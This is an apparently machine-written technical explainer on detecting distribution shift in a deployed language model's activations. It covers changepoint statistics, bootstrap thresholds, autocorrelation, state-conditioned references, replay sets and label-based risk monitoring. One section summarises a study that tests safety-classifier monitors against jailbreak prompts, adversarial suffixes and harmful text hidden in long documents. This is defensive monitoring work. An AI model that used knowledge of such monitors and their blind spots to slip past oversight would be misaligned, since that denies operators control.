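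An operator can measure the two timescales separately. To find directions that reflect the subject of a text, they would apply slow feature analysis to consecutive tokens within each prompt, leaving out tokens with massive activations. They would then average the scores over each prompt and compute the variance of the window means over several weeks of normal use. If a subject direction is steady over those weeks, even a small lasting change in its mean is worth an alarm.

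## Setting the alarm when normal inputs change over time

Once the directions are fixed, the operator must decide when the stream of scores should trigger an alarm. The operator needs a statistic that grows after a shift and a threshold that it rarely passes under normal conditions. Xie frames language model monitoring the same way in a position paper without experiments. The usual threshold formulas assume independent observations and a single set of normal conditions, but deployed models rarely meet either assumption.

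### A statistic that searches for the start of the change

A window of fixed length dilutes a recent shift. Suppose the mean score rises by two standard deviations and ten observations have arrived since. The mean of the latest 50 observations is then 2.8 standard errors above normal, while the mean of the latest ten is 6.3 above.

Tveten and Glad avoid this dilution by trying many possible starting points. At each step they split the scores along a direction at a candidate change time $k$ and compute

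$$\ell_k = \frac{n}{2}\ln S^2 - \frac{n_b}{2}\ln S_b^2 - \frac{n_a}{2}\ln S_a^2.$$

$n_b$ and $S_b^2$ are the number and variance of the scores up to $k$, including the reference data. $n_a$ and $S_a^2$ are the number and variance of the scores after $k$, and $n$ and $S^2$ are the number and variance of all scores together. The log-likelihood ratio $\ell_k$ measures how much better two normal distributions fit the data than one. If 200 reference scores with a variance of 1 are followed by ten with the same variance and a mean two higher, $\ell_k$ is about 17.5 at the true change time. When nothing has changed, $\ell_k$ averages about 1.

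Tveten and Glad add up $\ell_k$ over the monitored directions, take the largest sum over the last 200 candidate times, and raise an alarm if it passes the threshold. Very recent candidates need a correction, because a variance estimated from a few scores is often far too small. With two scores after $k$, $2\ell_k$ averages about 3.9 instead of 2, and with ten it averages 2.2. They divide $\ell_k$ by a factor that brings the average back to 2. (Their text gives the target as 4, but their formula uses the correct value.)

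The scores before $k$ include everything since monitoring began, which makes the statistic less sensitive to small shifts that go unnoticed at first. Suppose such a shift occurs at the start of monitoring, after 200 reference observations. Once 1,000 more observations have arrived, at least four fifths of the "before" scores come from after the shift, so the difference between the two parts is at most a fifth of its original size. An operator who worries about small lasting shifts can compute the "before" part from the reference data alone.

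### A threshold from simulated normal data

The 200 splits overlap, so their statistics are strongly correlated and no standard table gives the threshold for the largest one. Tveten and Glad find it with a bootstrap, which simulates data without a change and records how often the monitor raises an alarm:

1. Estimate the mean and covariance matrix from the reference data, and choose the components to monitor.
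2. Draw an artificial reference set of the same size from a normal distribution with that mean and covariance matrix.
3. Estimate the means, standard deviations and components again from the artificial set, keeping the same positions, such as the last ten.
4. Draw artificial new observations from the same distribution, run the monitor on them for the chosen period, and note whether it raises an alarm.
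5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 many times, and adjust the threshold until the share of runs with an alarm matches the target.

A quicker method is to record the highest value of the statistic in each run. For a false alarm probability of 1%, the threshold is the 99th percentile of these values.

The threshold from step 3 accounts for error in the estimated directions and variances. It is valid only for the reference set, components and number of candidate times used in the simulation, so the operator has to repeat the simulation if any of these change. The computing time depends mainly on the number of monitored components and much less on the width of the layer.

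Activations are often far from normally distributed. In that case, Tveten and Glad suggest drawing from a distribution with heavier tails or resampling the recorded vectors. But resampling can fail on a whole layer. An operator who draws 5,000 times with replacement from 5,000 vectors gets only about 3,160 different ones. That is fewer than the layer's 4,096 dimensions, so every artificial reference set has directions with no variance.

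The simulation is easier to run for a wide layer if the operator records the scores on held-out reference data, as recommended earlier for estimating the variances. The simulation can then resample these scores and only has to re-estimate their means and variances.

The operator also has to choose the period that the false alarm probability covers. Tveten and Glad note that the average time to a false alarm is roughly the period divided by that probability. Their setting of 1% within 100 steps therefore gives about one false alarm every 10,000 steps, or one a day for a chatbot that receives 10,000 prompts a day. An operator who would accept one a month can aim for 1% within 3,000 prompts.

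### What autocorrelation does to false alarms

These thresholds are too low if neighbouring observations resemble each other. Xie argues that conversations with several turns, retrieval systems and tools all create such dependence in language models. The simplest model of it is a first-order autoregression, in which each score is $\rho$ times the previous one plus independent noise. The variance of the mean of $N$ scores is then about

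$$\frac{\sigma^2}{N}\cdot\frac{1+\rho}{1-\rho},$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of a single score. At $\rho = 0.9$ the second factor is 19, so 1,000 observations are worth only about 53 independent ones. The mean varies about 4.3 times as much as a test for independent data assumes, and a test set for 5% false alarms gives 65%:

| Correlation between consecutive scores | Independent observations that 1,000 are worth | False alarms from a 5% test |
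|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 5% |
| 0.2 | 667 | 11% |
| 0.5 | 334 | 26% |
| 0.9 | 53 | 65% |
| 0.99 | 6 | 88% |

The correlation between consecutive scores can also be close to zero when dependence between scores causes many false alarms. Suppose 1,000 prompts come from 50 conversations of 20 turns each, and scores from the same conversation have a correlation of 0.3. The variance of the mean is then $1 + 19 \times 0.3 = 6.7$ times its value for independent prompts, and a test designed for a 5% false alarm rate has a rate of 45%. If the 50 conversations take place at the same time, consecutive prompts mostly come from different conversations, so their scores have a correlation close to zero. The earlier check on the variance of window means would still detect the dependence.

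One remedy is to predict each score from the previous ones and monitor the prediction errors, which Tveten and Glad mention as a way to use their method on dependent data. In the autoregression with $\rho = 0.9$, if the scores have a standard deviation of 1, the errors are independent with a standard deviation of 0.44. A lasting shift of 1 in the scores moves the first error by 1, or 2.3 of its standard deviations, but later errors by only 0.1, because later predictions are based on shifted scores. Over 1,000 observations, the shift amounts to about 7.3 standard errors, the same as in a correctly calibrated test on the raw scores. Monitoring prediction errors makes the ordinary threshold valid again but doesn't recover the information lost to autocorrelation.

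### Resampling in blocks

A block bootstrap simulates scores without a model of how observations depend on one another. The operator cuts the reference data into blocks of consecutive observations, draws whole blocks at random with replacement, and joins them together. Each block keeps its original correlations, so the simulated scores fluctuate almost as much as real ones, though some correlation is lost where the blocks join.

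The blocks must be much longer than the time over which scores stay correlated. In the example with $\rho = 0.9$, the 5% test on 1,000 observations has a false alarm rate of 65% if the operator resamples single observations. With plenty of reference data, blocks of 10 lower this to 22%, blocks of 50 to 8% and blocks of 200 to just over 5%. But longer blocks mean fewer blocks to draw from. Five hundred reference observations contain only ten separate blocks of 50, too few to show reliably how much block means vary.

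In the chemical-plant test, Tveten and Glad used a lag of five observations for the bootstrap too. This was enough for the tailored components, which raised false alarms in at most 0.8% of runs, but not for the major components, whose scores stay correlated for much longer. An operator who chose directions by timescale could give the slow ones longer bootstrap blocks and a separate threshold.

For a language model, the natural blocks are whole conversations if the main concern is dependence within conversations, and whole days or weeks if use follows a daily or weekly cycle. Eight weeks of reference data provide only eight weekly blocks.

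Block resampling also raises the threshold, so a shift must be larger or last longer before the monitor detects it. When the normal variation has a known cause, such as the time of day, the operator can do better by removing that variation from the comparison.

### Several normal states

*Sensitivity of principal components to system changes in the presence of non-stationarity*, by Bette, Schreckenberg and Guhr, measures how much such knowledge helps. They extended Tveten's simulations to systems that switch between three or seven normal states, with 20 or 100 variables. The states differed in their means, standard deviations or correlations, and the change to detect was always in that same property. In one version they drew the states independently, and in another they derived all of them from a single state. For each setting they generated 1,000 sets of states and applied 1,000 random changes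 to each set.

With knowledge of the state, they compared the changed system with the state it would otherwise have been in, using that state's own principal components. Without it, they compared the system with the average of all states. Normal states differ from this average too, so they subtracted the largest of those differences:

$$\max\Big(0,\; H(\text{changed}, \text{average}) - \max_s H(\text{state } s, \text{average})\Big).$$

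In the earlier language example, English prompts have an average score of −2 and German ones +2. The average state has a mean of 0, and its standard deviation is 1 because Bette and colleagues average the variances within states. Each language is then at a Hellinger distance of 0.63 from the average state. If the average German score rises from 2 to 3, the distance from normal German is 0.34 and the distance from the average state is 0.82. Subtracting the normal 0.63 from 0.82 leaves 0.19. If the average German score falls from 2 to 1 instead, the distance from normal German is still 0.34, but nothing is left after the subtraction because the system has moved closer to the average state.

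Averaging over states can completely hide a change in correlation. If two activations have a correlation of 0.8 in one state and −0.8 in another, their average correlation is 0. Suppose the correlation in the first state then falls to 0. The first state's minor component has a sensitivity of 0.37 to this change, but the changed system looks exactly like the average.

In the simulations, with both 20 and 100 variables, knowing the state increased the average sensitivity to changes in the mean, standard deviation and correlation. For changes in correlation, it helped the minor components most, although these were already the most sensitive. When the state was unknown, the minor components could still detect some changes in correlation with three states, but no component could with seven. The average of many unrelated correlation matrices is close to the identity matrix, so its eigenvectors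 no longer reflect how the variables behave in any state. Changes in the mean also became undetectable with seven states if the state was unknown. Knowing the state helped the components more evenly for changes in the mean, but for changes in standard deviation it again helped mostly the minor ones.

The loss of all sensitivity at seven states depends partly on how Bette and colleagues measured it. As the number of states grows, the largest distance between any state and the average tends to grow too, and a single unusual state raises the threshold for all the others. The normal states also differed greatly from each other. When they were unrelated, each variable's mean could lie anywhere between −3 and 3 in each state, while a change moved only some of the variables, by at most 3. An operator whose normal states differ less would lose less sensitivity by ignoring them.

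The simulations also make several simplifying assumptions:

- The data are normally distributed, and the means and covariances are known exactly.
- The states are distinct and equally common, with no gradual transitions.
- The monitor always has the correct label for the current state.
- The states and the change differ in one property only, and correlations can weaken but not strengthen.

The second and third assumptions are the hardest to meet with a language model. Users' habits often change gradually, and a new kind of prompt may not belong to any known state.

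### The Cologne traffic data

Bette and colleagues also tested the idea on 2015 traffic counts from 35 detectors on the motorway ring around Cologne. They took Mondays to Thursdays outside public holidays as normal, and tried to detect a Sunday and the start of the summer holidays. They computed a correlation matrix for each hour and sorted the matrices into two clusters. In one, traffic at all detectors rose and fell together, mostly from 5 to 7 a.m. and at 8 p.m. In the other, the detectors were largely uncorrelated. They treated each unbroken run of hours in the same cluster as a state, which gave five time-of-day states.

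The threshold was the largest Hellinger distance on one ordinary workday, with a separate threshold for each state. When a single hour above the threshold counted as a detection, using the five states made detection easier overall, although some components did worse. When the average distance had to exceed the threshold, some components detected a change with the states, but none detected either change without them.

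This comparison somewhat favours the states, because a detection in any of the five counted, which gives five chances instead of one. The state at 8 p.m. also lasts only an hour, so its average is a single value. One ordinary workday is also little evidence of how much normal traffic varies.

The traffic data did not confirm a general advantage of minor components. Bette and colleagues explain that this advantage holds only on average over many systems, which is consistent with Tveten's simulations.

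### A separate reference for each state

Suppose the chatbot in the language example receives English prompts by day and German ones at night, in equal numbers, and the German scores then rise permanently by 0.5. The following table shows how far the mean of 50 night-time prompts lies from three possible references, in standard errors:

| Reference | Normal night | First night after the shift | A month later |
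|---|---|---|---|
| All prompts together | 6.3 | 7.9 | 7.9 |
| German prompts from the original reference data | 0 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| German prompts from the previous night | 0 | 3.5 | 0 |

With a single reference for all prompts, the monitor raises an alarm every night. If the operator raises the threshold enough to stop these alarms, the monitor also misses the shift. The German reference data solve the problem as long as the monitor is given the language of each prompt.

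Estimating a separate mean for each state takes little data. If the operator divides 5,000 independent reference prompts among seven states, each state has about 714, and the error in its mean adds only 7% to the variance of the comparison with a window of 50. Estimating separate principal components takes far more data, since 714 vectors can't determine the minor components of a layer with 4,096 dimensions. A practical compromise is to subtract each state's mean from its own vectors, compute one set of components from all of them together, and keep a separate mean and variance for each state along these components. This removes the differences in means between states from the covariance matrix, but it doesn't help if the correlations differ between states, which is when knowing the state helped the minor components most.

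A monitor with a separate reference for each state can't detect a change in how common the states are. If German prompts rise from half of the traffic to nearly all of it, every German window still looks normal. To detect this kind of change, an operator can also monitor the number of prompts in each state.

The labels for each window's state should come from something other than the monitored scores, such as the clock, the customer account or a language detector. If the monitor instead assigns each window to the state whose scores it most resembles, it will compare a shifted window with the reference that makes the shift look smallest.

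### Conditioning on known context

Some normal variation is continuous, such as changes in prompt length, the time of day or the share of each kind of customer. *Context-Aware Drift Detection* (Cobb and Van Looveren, 2022) describes a test for changes in the data that variables like these, called the context, can't explain. The test allows the distribution of the context to change, and counts as drift only a change in the distribution of the data for a given context.

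Their method compares each new observation mainly with reference observations from similar contexts. They set aside a quarter of the new contexts. For each of these, they measure the difference between the new and reference data, giving the most weight to observations from similar contexts, and then average the differences. They measure each difference with the maximum mean discrepancy, a kernel-based distance that responds to changes in a distribution's spread or shape as well as its mean.

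To find the threshold, the method repeatedly reassigns the labels "new" and "reference" at random. It trains a classifier to estimate the probability that an observation is new given its context, then draws each label with that probability. Plain shuffling would give night-time and daytime prompts the same chance of being labelled new, even when night-time prompts are more likely to be new.

Cobb and Van Looveren first tried the context-aware test on simulated scores that equalled the context plus noise, with 1,000 reference and 1,000 new observations. The only change was that the new observations covered a narrower range of contexts, as happens when a night-time batch is compared with a reference set from the whole day. They measured how far the p-values were from the uniform distribution they should follow, on a scale from 0 to 1 where a well-calibrated test usually scores between 0.05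 and 0.15. When the standard deviation of the context fell to half its old value or less, an ordinary test scored between 0.96 and 1.00, so it would raise an alarm on almost every batch. The context-aware test scored between 0.06 and 0.10.

A simpler remedy is to keep only the reference observations whose contexts match the new ones and then run an ordinary test. This was nearly as well calibrated as the context-aware test in the simple simulations but less sensitive. In one experiment, the new contexts formed two clusters, and the mean of the data rose by 0.25 in one of them. With 1,024 observations, the context-aware test reached an AUROC of 0.80, compared with 0.68 for the simpler remedy. Matching the reference data corrects the mix of contexts, but the ordinary test still compares observations across clusters, which adds noise.

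The experiment closest to monitoring activations used ImageNet photographs, represented by the outputs of a pretrained vision network. The context was a classifier's predicted probabilities for six broad classes. The context-aware test stayed calibrated when a batch contained only some of the predicted classes, but the simpler remedy did not. When the images changed within one or two classes, the context-aware test was also more sensitive than an ordinary test, which had to compare all classes at once. The two tests were about equally sensitive when images changed within three or more classes.

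A monitor that already projects activations onto a few directions can use a version that takes less computation. The operator fits a regression on the reference data to predict each score from the context, then monitors the prediction errors. In the simulated example, the context and the noise each have a variance of 1, so the raw scores have a variance of 2. If a window of 50 has an average context of 1, its mean raw score is 5 standard errors from normal, but its expected mean prediction error is still 0. A regression on the mean can miss changes in spread or shape that Cobb and Van Looveren's test can detect.

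Conditioning hides every change that the context explains, so operators should choose the context carefully. An operator who conditions on prompt length will get no alarm when users start pasting in long documents, unless these documents also differ from the long prompts in the reference data. Conditional tests also can't be used for contexts that the reference data don't contain. If all reference prompts have fewer than 2,000 tokens, there is nothing similar to compare a 10,000-token prompt with, and the operator should report such prompts separately.

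### Rolling and fixed references

When the operator can't identify the cause of normal drift, they can compare each window with the ones just before it. Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt tested this in *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) on simulated groups of language model agents that learned from each other while the correct answers to some questions changed. They monitored a one-dimensional summary of the agents' responses, without access to activations. Normal learning triggered repeated alarms when the alarm limits were set from a fixed early period, but the summary stayed mostly within limits set from the previous 200 steps.

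Helm and colleagues then made one agent's answers go wrong, either quickly or gradually. When the fault developed over 10 steps, the rolling limits revealed it clearly. When it developed over 800 steps, the limits moved with it and the summary stayed mostly inside them, even though the other agents' accuracy fell and did not recover. They conjecture that every monitor faces a trade-off between flagging legitimate change and missing slow faults.

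The size of the effect is easy to calculate. Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 1, each window holds 400 independent inputs, and the reference consists of 20 windows. The difference between a window's mean and the reference mean then has a standard error of 0.051. If the true mean rises by 0.002 per window, a rolling reference made up of the latest 20 windows lags behind by 10.5 windows on average, so the difference never exceeds 0.021. The following table compares this slow rise with a sudden rise of 0.2, in standard errors:

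| Windows since the shift began | Slow, fixed reference | Slow, rolling reference | Sudden, fixed reference | Sudden, rolling reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| 10 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 3.9 | 2.1 |
| 20 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 3.9 | 0.2 |
| 100 | 3.9 | 0.4 | 3.9 | 0 |
| 500 | 19.5 | 0.4 | 3.9 | 0 |

After 500 windows, the slow shift has moved the mean by one standard deviation. The monitor with the rolling reference still has only a 1.7% chance per window of raising an alarm, barely above its 1% false alarm rate. With the fixed reference, the chance is 91% by window 100. The sudden shift is also detectable with the rolling reference, but only briefly, because the shifted data completely replace the old reference data within 20 windows.

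The operator should therefore keep a fixed reference alongside the rolling one and divide the false alarm rate between them. The rolling comparison can have narrow limits because it only has to allow for variation over a few windows. The fixed comparison needs limits wide enough for the drift the operator accepts, which they can estimate from the variance of window means over the whole reference period. This makes the fixed comparison most useful along steady directions, where there is little drift to allow for.

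A gap between the rolling reference and the current window makes slow shifts easier to detect. If the 20 reference windows end 100 windows before the current one, the slow rise in the table produces a difference of 0.22, or 4.3 standard errors. But normal drift over the same 100 windows also counts as a change. The operator should also keep windows that triggered an alarm out of the rolling reference until someone has looked at them. Otherwise, a real shift becomes part of the reference while someone is still investigating it.

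A rolling reference should update the means and variances along the directions but not the directions themselves. Tveten and Glad keep their directions fixed because changing them would require recomputing every past score. New directions would also make the scores in the fixed comparison meaningless unless the operator had stored the original activation vectors.

If the fixed comparison raises an alarm and the new inputs turn out to be harmless, the operator can record a new fixed reference. They should also keep the original to detect shifts that build up over several updates. Five updates that each accept a shift of 0.4 standard deviations in the same direction add up to 2 standard deviations, and comparing inputs with only the latest reference would not reveal that total.

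## Testing the chosen directions before and after deployment

The thresholds and sensitivities so far depend on assumptions about the scores, so the operator should measure how the finished monitor behaves before relying on it. They first freeze the directions, the reference means and variances, and the threshold. If they adjust any of these after seeing a test result, they need new data for the next test. The full procedure has six steps:

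1. Run the frozen monitor on a later period of normal traffic and count the alarms.
2. Mix known shifts into that traffic at several strengths, and record the detection delay for each direction and for the whole monitor.
3. Repeat step 2 with the same number of random directions, and with the model's outputs alone.
4. Calculate how much of each test shift falls outside the monitored directions.
5. After launch, replay a fixed set of inputs regularly, and refit the monitor after every model update.
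6. When an alarm sounds, label a small random sample of recent inputs to find out whether the model's answers have got worse.

### False alarms on later traffic

A test period without false alarms is weak evidence that the false alarm rate is low, unless the period is long. If false alarms occur independently at an average of one a month, there is a 5% chance of seeing none in three months. An operator who wants to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one a month would therefore need about three months without a false alarm.

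A temporary, looser threshold makes it quicker to check the false alarm rate. With a 1% false alarm rate per window, 1,000 independent windows should produce about ten alarms, and any number from 4 to 17 is consistent with the target. A much higher number means the reference data lack some normal variation or the windows aren't independent. This check is less informative about the strict threshold, which depends on rarer scores.

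The operator should also look at the inputs behind each alarm, since a real shift during the test period would otherwise count as a false alarm.

### Test shifts of graded size

Useful test shifts include a new language, a different mix of topics, a new prompt template and corrupted inputs, such as misspelled or cut-off documents. The operator controls the strength by choosing what share of the traffic to replace. Suppose that prompts in a new language score two standard deviations higher along one direction, and that the monitor tests the mean of every 50 prompts with a 1% false alarm rate:

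| Share of prompts in the new language | Movement of the mean score | Chance of an alarm per window | Mean delay in prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.1 | 4.5% | about 1,100 |
| 10% | 0.2 | 16% | about 310 |
| 25% | 0.5 | 77% | about 65 |
| 100% | 2 | nearly 100% | 50 |

Many directions would detect the shift at full strength, so weaker versions of it are better for comparing directions. Whether a delay is acceptable depends on the traffic. A delay of 1,100 prompts is less than three hours for a service that receives 10,000 prompts a day, but 11 days for one that receives 100. If a direction doesn't shorten the delay for any test shift, monitoring it mostly adds noise.

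Operators can also take test shifts from real traffic. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026) used WildChat, a collection of a million user queries to OpenAI models. It divided the English prompts by month, type of user and location, which gave 192 pairings of training and test data. The shifts were measured with MAUVE, a score that is close to 0 when two sets of texts differ greatly. The score averaged 0.54 between earlier and later prompts but only 0.05 between regions. The shift grew with the time between prompts, so operators can get test shifts of different strengths by varying the gap between the months they compare.

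The test prompts must be different from those the operator used to choose the directions, because results on the same prompts can be misleading. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) randomly divided 500 ordinary prompts into two groups and trained a logistic classifier to tell the groups apart using 768 activations. Although there was no real difference between the groups, the classifier was right for 94% of the training examples. It did no better than chance on held-out examples.

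### Random directions and outputs as baselines

The operator can compare the monitor with random directions to see how much choosing the directions helped. They can draw 20 random sets, each with as many directions as the monitor, and set every threshold the same way. If the chosen set were no better than a random one, it would have a 1 in 21 chance of beating all 20.

No published study appears to compare different choices of activation direction for detecting distribution shift in a deployed language model. The closest is *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (2026), which compares directions for predicting whether a model's verdicts on computer programs are right. It trained probes on a six-dimensional subspace, selected for its causal effect on the verdict, and on three random subspaces of the same size.

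In Qwen3-Coder, the selected subspace reached an AUROC of 0.70–0.75 under a shift in language, compared with 0.48–0.61 for random subspaces and 0.67 for all activations. In gpt-oss, the selected subspace did better than random ones at some layers, but was close to chance at the layers where the selection method had fully converged. The choice of directions can therefore matter a lot, but directions that work well for a probe under a shift may be poor at detecting that shift.

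The operator can check whether recording activations is worthwhile by comparing it with monitoring outputs. For a chatbot, the operator can monitor reply length, refusal rate and the average log-probability of the generated tokens.

A fair comparison between two monitors gives them the same amount of reference data. In one of Leong's experiments, a betting test, which accumulates evidence over the whole stream, had 500 reference scores and detected a weak shift in all ten streams. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test with 100 reference scores detected it in only four. When both had 500, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test also detected the shift in all ten streams, after an average of 72 prompts compared with 123 for the betting test.

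### A test on four safety classifiers

Leong's main experiment tested a monitor on outputs in this way, using four safety classifiers that estimate the probability that a prompt is harmful. DeBERTa and Text-Moderation are small models with 86 million parameters each, while Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma are language models with 8 billion and 9 billion parameters, respectively. The monitor used a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to compare the latest 100 or 200 probabilities with the first 100 or 200 in the stream.

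Each stream contained 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 shifted ones. The shifted prompts were paraphrases of harmful prompts, versions in Singlish (a form of English spoken in Singapore), harmful passages inside long harmless texts, published jailbreak prompts, or prompts with suffixes optimised to fool a classifier. With 20 random seeds and two window sizes, this made 800 combinations. Leong set each threshold at the 97th percentile of the highest values that the statistic reached in 50 streams without a shift. These are the false alarm rates on unshifted streams and the average delays in prompts:

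| Classifier | False alarms | Paraphrase | Singlish | Long texts | Jailbreaks | Suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 9.5% | 28.4 | 32.2 | 24.5 | 23.5 | 36.5 |
| Text-Moderation | 2.0% | 34.6 | 33.2 | 29.6 | 24.8 | 25.3 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 3.0% | 69.6 | 93.9 | 47.2 | 42.4 | 27.9 |
| ShieldGemma | 8.0% | 85.6 | 83.3 | 43.9 | 27.6 | 27.7 |

Every shifted stream eventually triggered an alarm, but Leong counted only 86.8% as valid detections. In the rest, the alarm came before the shift, or a paired stream without a shift also triggered one. The delays depended on the combination of classifier and shift. Paraphrases took more than twice as long to detect with Llama Guard as with DeBERTa, while suffixes took less time with Llama Guard. So an operator can't assume that delays measured on one model apply to another.

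The false alarm rates are higher than they look because the streams were short. The monitor couldn't raise an alarm during the first 200 or 400 prompts, so each unshifted stream of 500 prompts tested it on only 300 or 100. At the same rates, a service with 10,000 prompts a day would get roughly one false alarm a day with Text-Moderation and five with DeBERTa. Some prompts also appeared in both the streams used to set the thresholds and those used to test them, so the rates aren't an independent estimate.

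When Leong tested DeBERTa on more varied traffic, made up of harmless prompts from five sources including code and creative writing, the false alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Setting the threshold again on a representative sample of this traffic lowered the rate to 2.6%.

Weak shifts were also hard to detect. In a simulation based on DeBERTa's scores, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test detected at least 80% of shifts only once shifted prompts made up 20% of the traffic. CUSUM, which keeps a running sum of deviations, reached that detection rate with 4%, after about 930 prompts. However, CUSUM's false alarm rate was 6.6% in one run on mixed traffic and nearly 100% in another, and Leong couldn't reconcile the two results.

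This monitor tracks the distribution of the classifier's probabilities. The reference prompts were harmless and most of the shifted ones were harmful, so even a classifier that made no mistakes would have triggered the monitor. Leong therefore doesn't claim that it detects lost accuracy. In the long-text condition, the software cut each text to 1,000 characters, which left only harmless text in 200 of the 300 examples.

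In a smaller experiment, Leong ran a kernel test on the whole activation vectors just before the output, which have 4,096 entries in Llama Guard. The test detected the shift in all 120 streams. Every window it ran on contained only shifted prompts, so its delays aren't comparable with those in the table. It also didn't test any particular choice of directions.

### The blind spot

To measure the blind spot at right angles to the monitored directions, the operator calculates how much of a shift lies on those directions. For a shift $\delta$ in the mean activation vector and $k$ perpendicular directions $v_j$ of length one, the share of its squared length is

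$$\frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k}(v_j^\top\delta)^2}{\lVert\delta\rVert^2}.$$

Over a complete set of 4,096 perpendicular directions, these shares add up to 1. If the shift points in a random direction, each share averages 1/4,096 by symmetry. Twenty monitored directions therefore capture 0.5% of the shift's squared length on average, and between 0.2% and 0.8% for about 95% of random shifts. With 200 directions the average is 4.9%, and capturing half on average would take 2,048 directions.

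The chance of detecting a shift depends on its overall size. Suppose all activations are standardised and uncorrelated, and the monitor adds up the squared scores along 20 randomly drawn directions for each window of 50, with a 1% false alarm rate. The monitor raises an alarm in only about 1.6% of windows if one activation moves by two standard deviations, but in about 80% if every activation moves by 0.17 standard deviations, up or down at random.

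The residual statistic $Q$, calculated from the window's average vector, covers the other 99.5% of the squared length. At its own 1% false alarm rate, $Q$ would detect the shift in the single activation in about 44% of windows, which supports the earlier advice to include it.

Real shifts don't point in random directions, so the operator should calculate the share for every recorded test shift. A share of 30% on 20 directions would be about 60 times the random average. But the share doesn't account for normal variation, so the operator should also compare the noncentrality on the monitored directions with the total, using variances from held-out data. If the directions aren't perpendicular, as is common with concept directions, the operator must first replace them with perpendicular ones that span the same subspace. Otherwise the formula counts some of the movement twice.

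### Telling a changed model from changed traffic

A replay set is the fixed set of inputs described earlier for checking a model update. Running it at regular intervals also reveals changes that the operator doesn't know about, and comparing its scores with those of live traffic narrows down the cause:

| Scores of replayed inputs | Scores of live traffic | Most likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Moved | The traffic changed |
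| Moved | Moved by about the same amount | The model or its software changed |
| Moved | Moved by a very different amount | Both changed, or the update affects some inputs more than others |

In the last case, an operator who still has the old model can run recent live inputs through it. If the inputs' scores on the old model also differ from those of the old reference data, the traffic has changed.

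Replay can detect small changes because it compares scores for the same prompts before and after an update. Suppose an update raises scores by 0.05 standard deviations on average, and the changes for individual prompts have a standard deviation of 0.1. With 200 replayed prompts, the average change is seven standard errors. If the operator instead compared two separate samples of 200 prompts, the same change would be only half a standard error. The operator should replay the set several times before any update to measure how much the scores vary from rounding alone.

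The replayed inputs should take the same route as live traffic, including the same system prompt and servers. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) lists fine-tuning, quantisation (storing the weights with less precision) and edited system prompts among the changes that can affect a deployed model. It adds that graphics processors, compiler settings and routing errors can change the outputs. An operator who knows about every change to the weights may still overlook a change elsewhere in the system.

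*Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (2026) runs a replay set of benchmark questions through a model before and after further training, and measures how far the mean activations at each layer move along two principal components. A monitor should use the old model's components for both versions, because components fitted to the new model may point in different directions. Replay also suits Pandey's directions without variance.

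Replay also works without access to activations. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) used the log-probabilities of returned tokens to detect changes as small as a single step of fine-tuning, and one-token prompts worked almost as well as longer ones. *You've Changed* (2025) compared text generated from the same prompts at different times, using a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test.

After every model update, the operator should run the reference inputs through the new model and recalculate the directions, means, variances and thresholds. Updating only the means would miss any change in which activations vary together. The operator then needs to repeat the tests for false alarms and shifts. The reference inputs themselves have to be kept, because the old model's activations can't be converted into the new model's.

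*Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) suggests a way to reduce this work. It describes activations relative to a set of anchor inputs instead of in a model's own coordinates. On trivia questions, its probes reached an average AUROC of 87.0% on new datasets with the same model, and 83.1% when both the dataset and the model changed. These probes classify single inputs, so an operator would still have to test whether drift thresholds also carry over.

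### Why an alarm doesn't show harm

An activation alarm shows only that the scores have moved. They may have moved because customers switched to a new template that the model handles as well as the old one. The shift may also be trivial, since in a batch of 10,000 inputs, a one-sided test with a 5% false alarm rate can detect a shift of 0.016 standard deviations.

One of DataEval's detectors avoids such alarms by capping the batch size at 75 when it calculates the standard error, so the mean has to move by about 0.2 standard deviations to trigger one. The detector can still raise an alarm for a large movement that is harmless.

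DataEval also describes a detector that monitors a classifier's uncertainty, measured by the entropy of its predicted probabilities. Lighting changes that don't affect the classifier's confidence don't trigger the detector, but it also misses inputs that the classifier gets wrong with high confidence.

Shifts in real prompts often matter for performance. Seegmiller and Preum fine-tuned three language models on prompts from one period, user group or region. They then used GPT-4o to compare these models' answers to new kinds of prompts with those of models trained on such prompts. The models trained on the original prompts lost 73% of the comparisons on average, and 88% when the new prompts came from a different user group. This shows that training on the new kinds of prompts helps, but not that the models trained on the original prompts answered the new kinds worse than the kind they were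 trained on.

The operator needs labels to find out whether the model's answers have got worse. Suppose the model normally gives wrong answers to 10% of inputs and the rate has risen to 20%. A test with a 1% false alarm rate would detect the increase about 40% of the time with a random sample of 50 labelled inputs, and about 95% of the time with a sample of 200. The sample has to be random because the inputs with the most unusual scores may have a high error rate even if the overall rate hasn't changed.

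### Combining a few labels with many predictions

*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, which supplements human labels with a second model's synthetic ones, tracks the deployed model's average loss since monitoring began, for example its error rate, and counts a shift as harmful when this average exceeds the normal loss by more than a set tolerance. At each step, it estimates the current loss as

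$$\hat{R} = \eta\,\tilde{L}_U + \big(L_H - \eta\,\tilde{L}_H\big).$$

$\tilde{L}_U$ is the average loss on inputs without human labels, computed with synthetic labels. $L_H$ is the average loss on inputs with human labels, computed with those labels, and $\tilde{L}_H$ is the average loss on the same inputs, computed with synthetic labels. The parameter $\eta$ controls how much the estimate relies on synthetic labels.

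Suppose $\eta = 1$ and the synthetic labels give an error rate of 12% on the inputs without human labels. On the human-labelled inputs, they give 14% but the true rate is 20%. That is 6 percentage points too low, so the estimate is 12% + 6% = 18%. As long as $\eta$ depends only on earlier data, poor synthetic labels make the estimate noisier, but it is still right on average.

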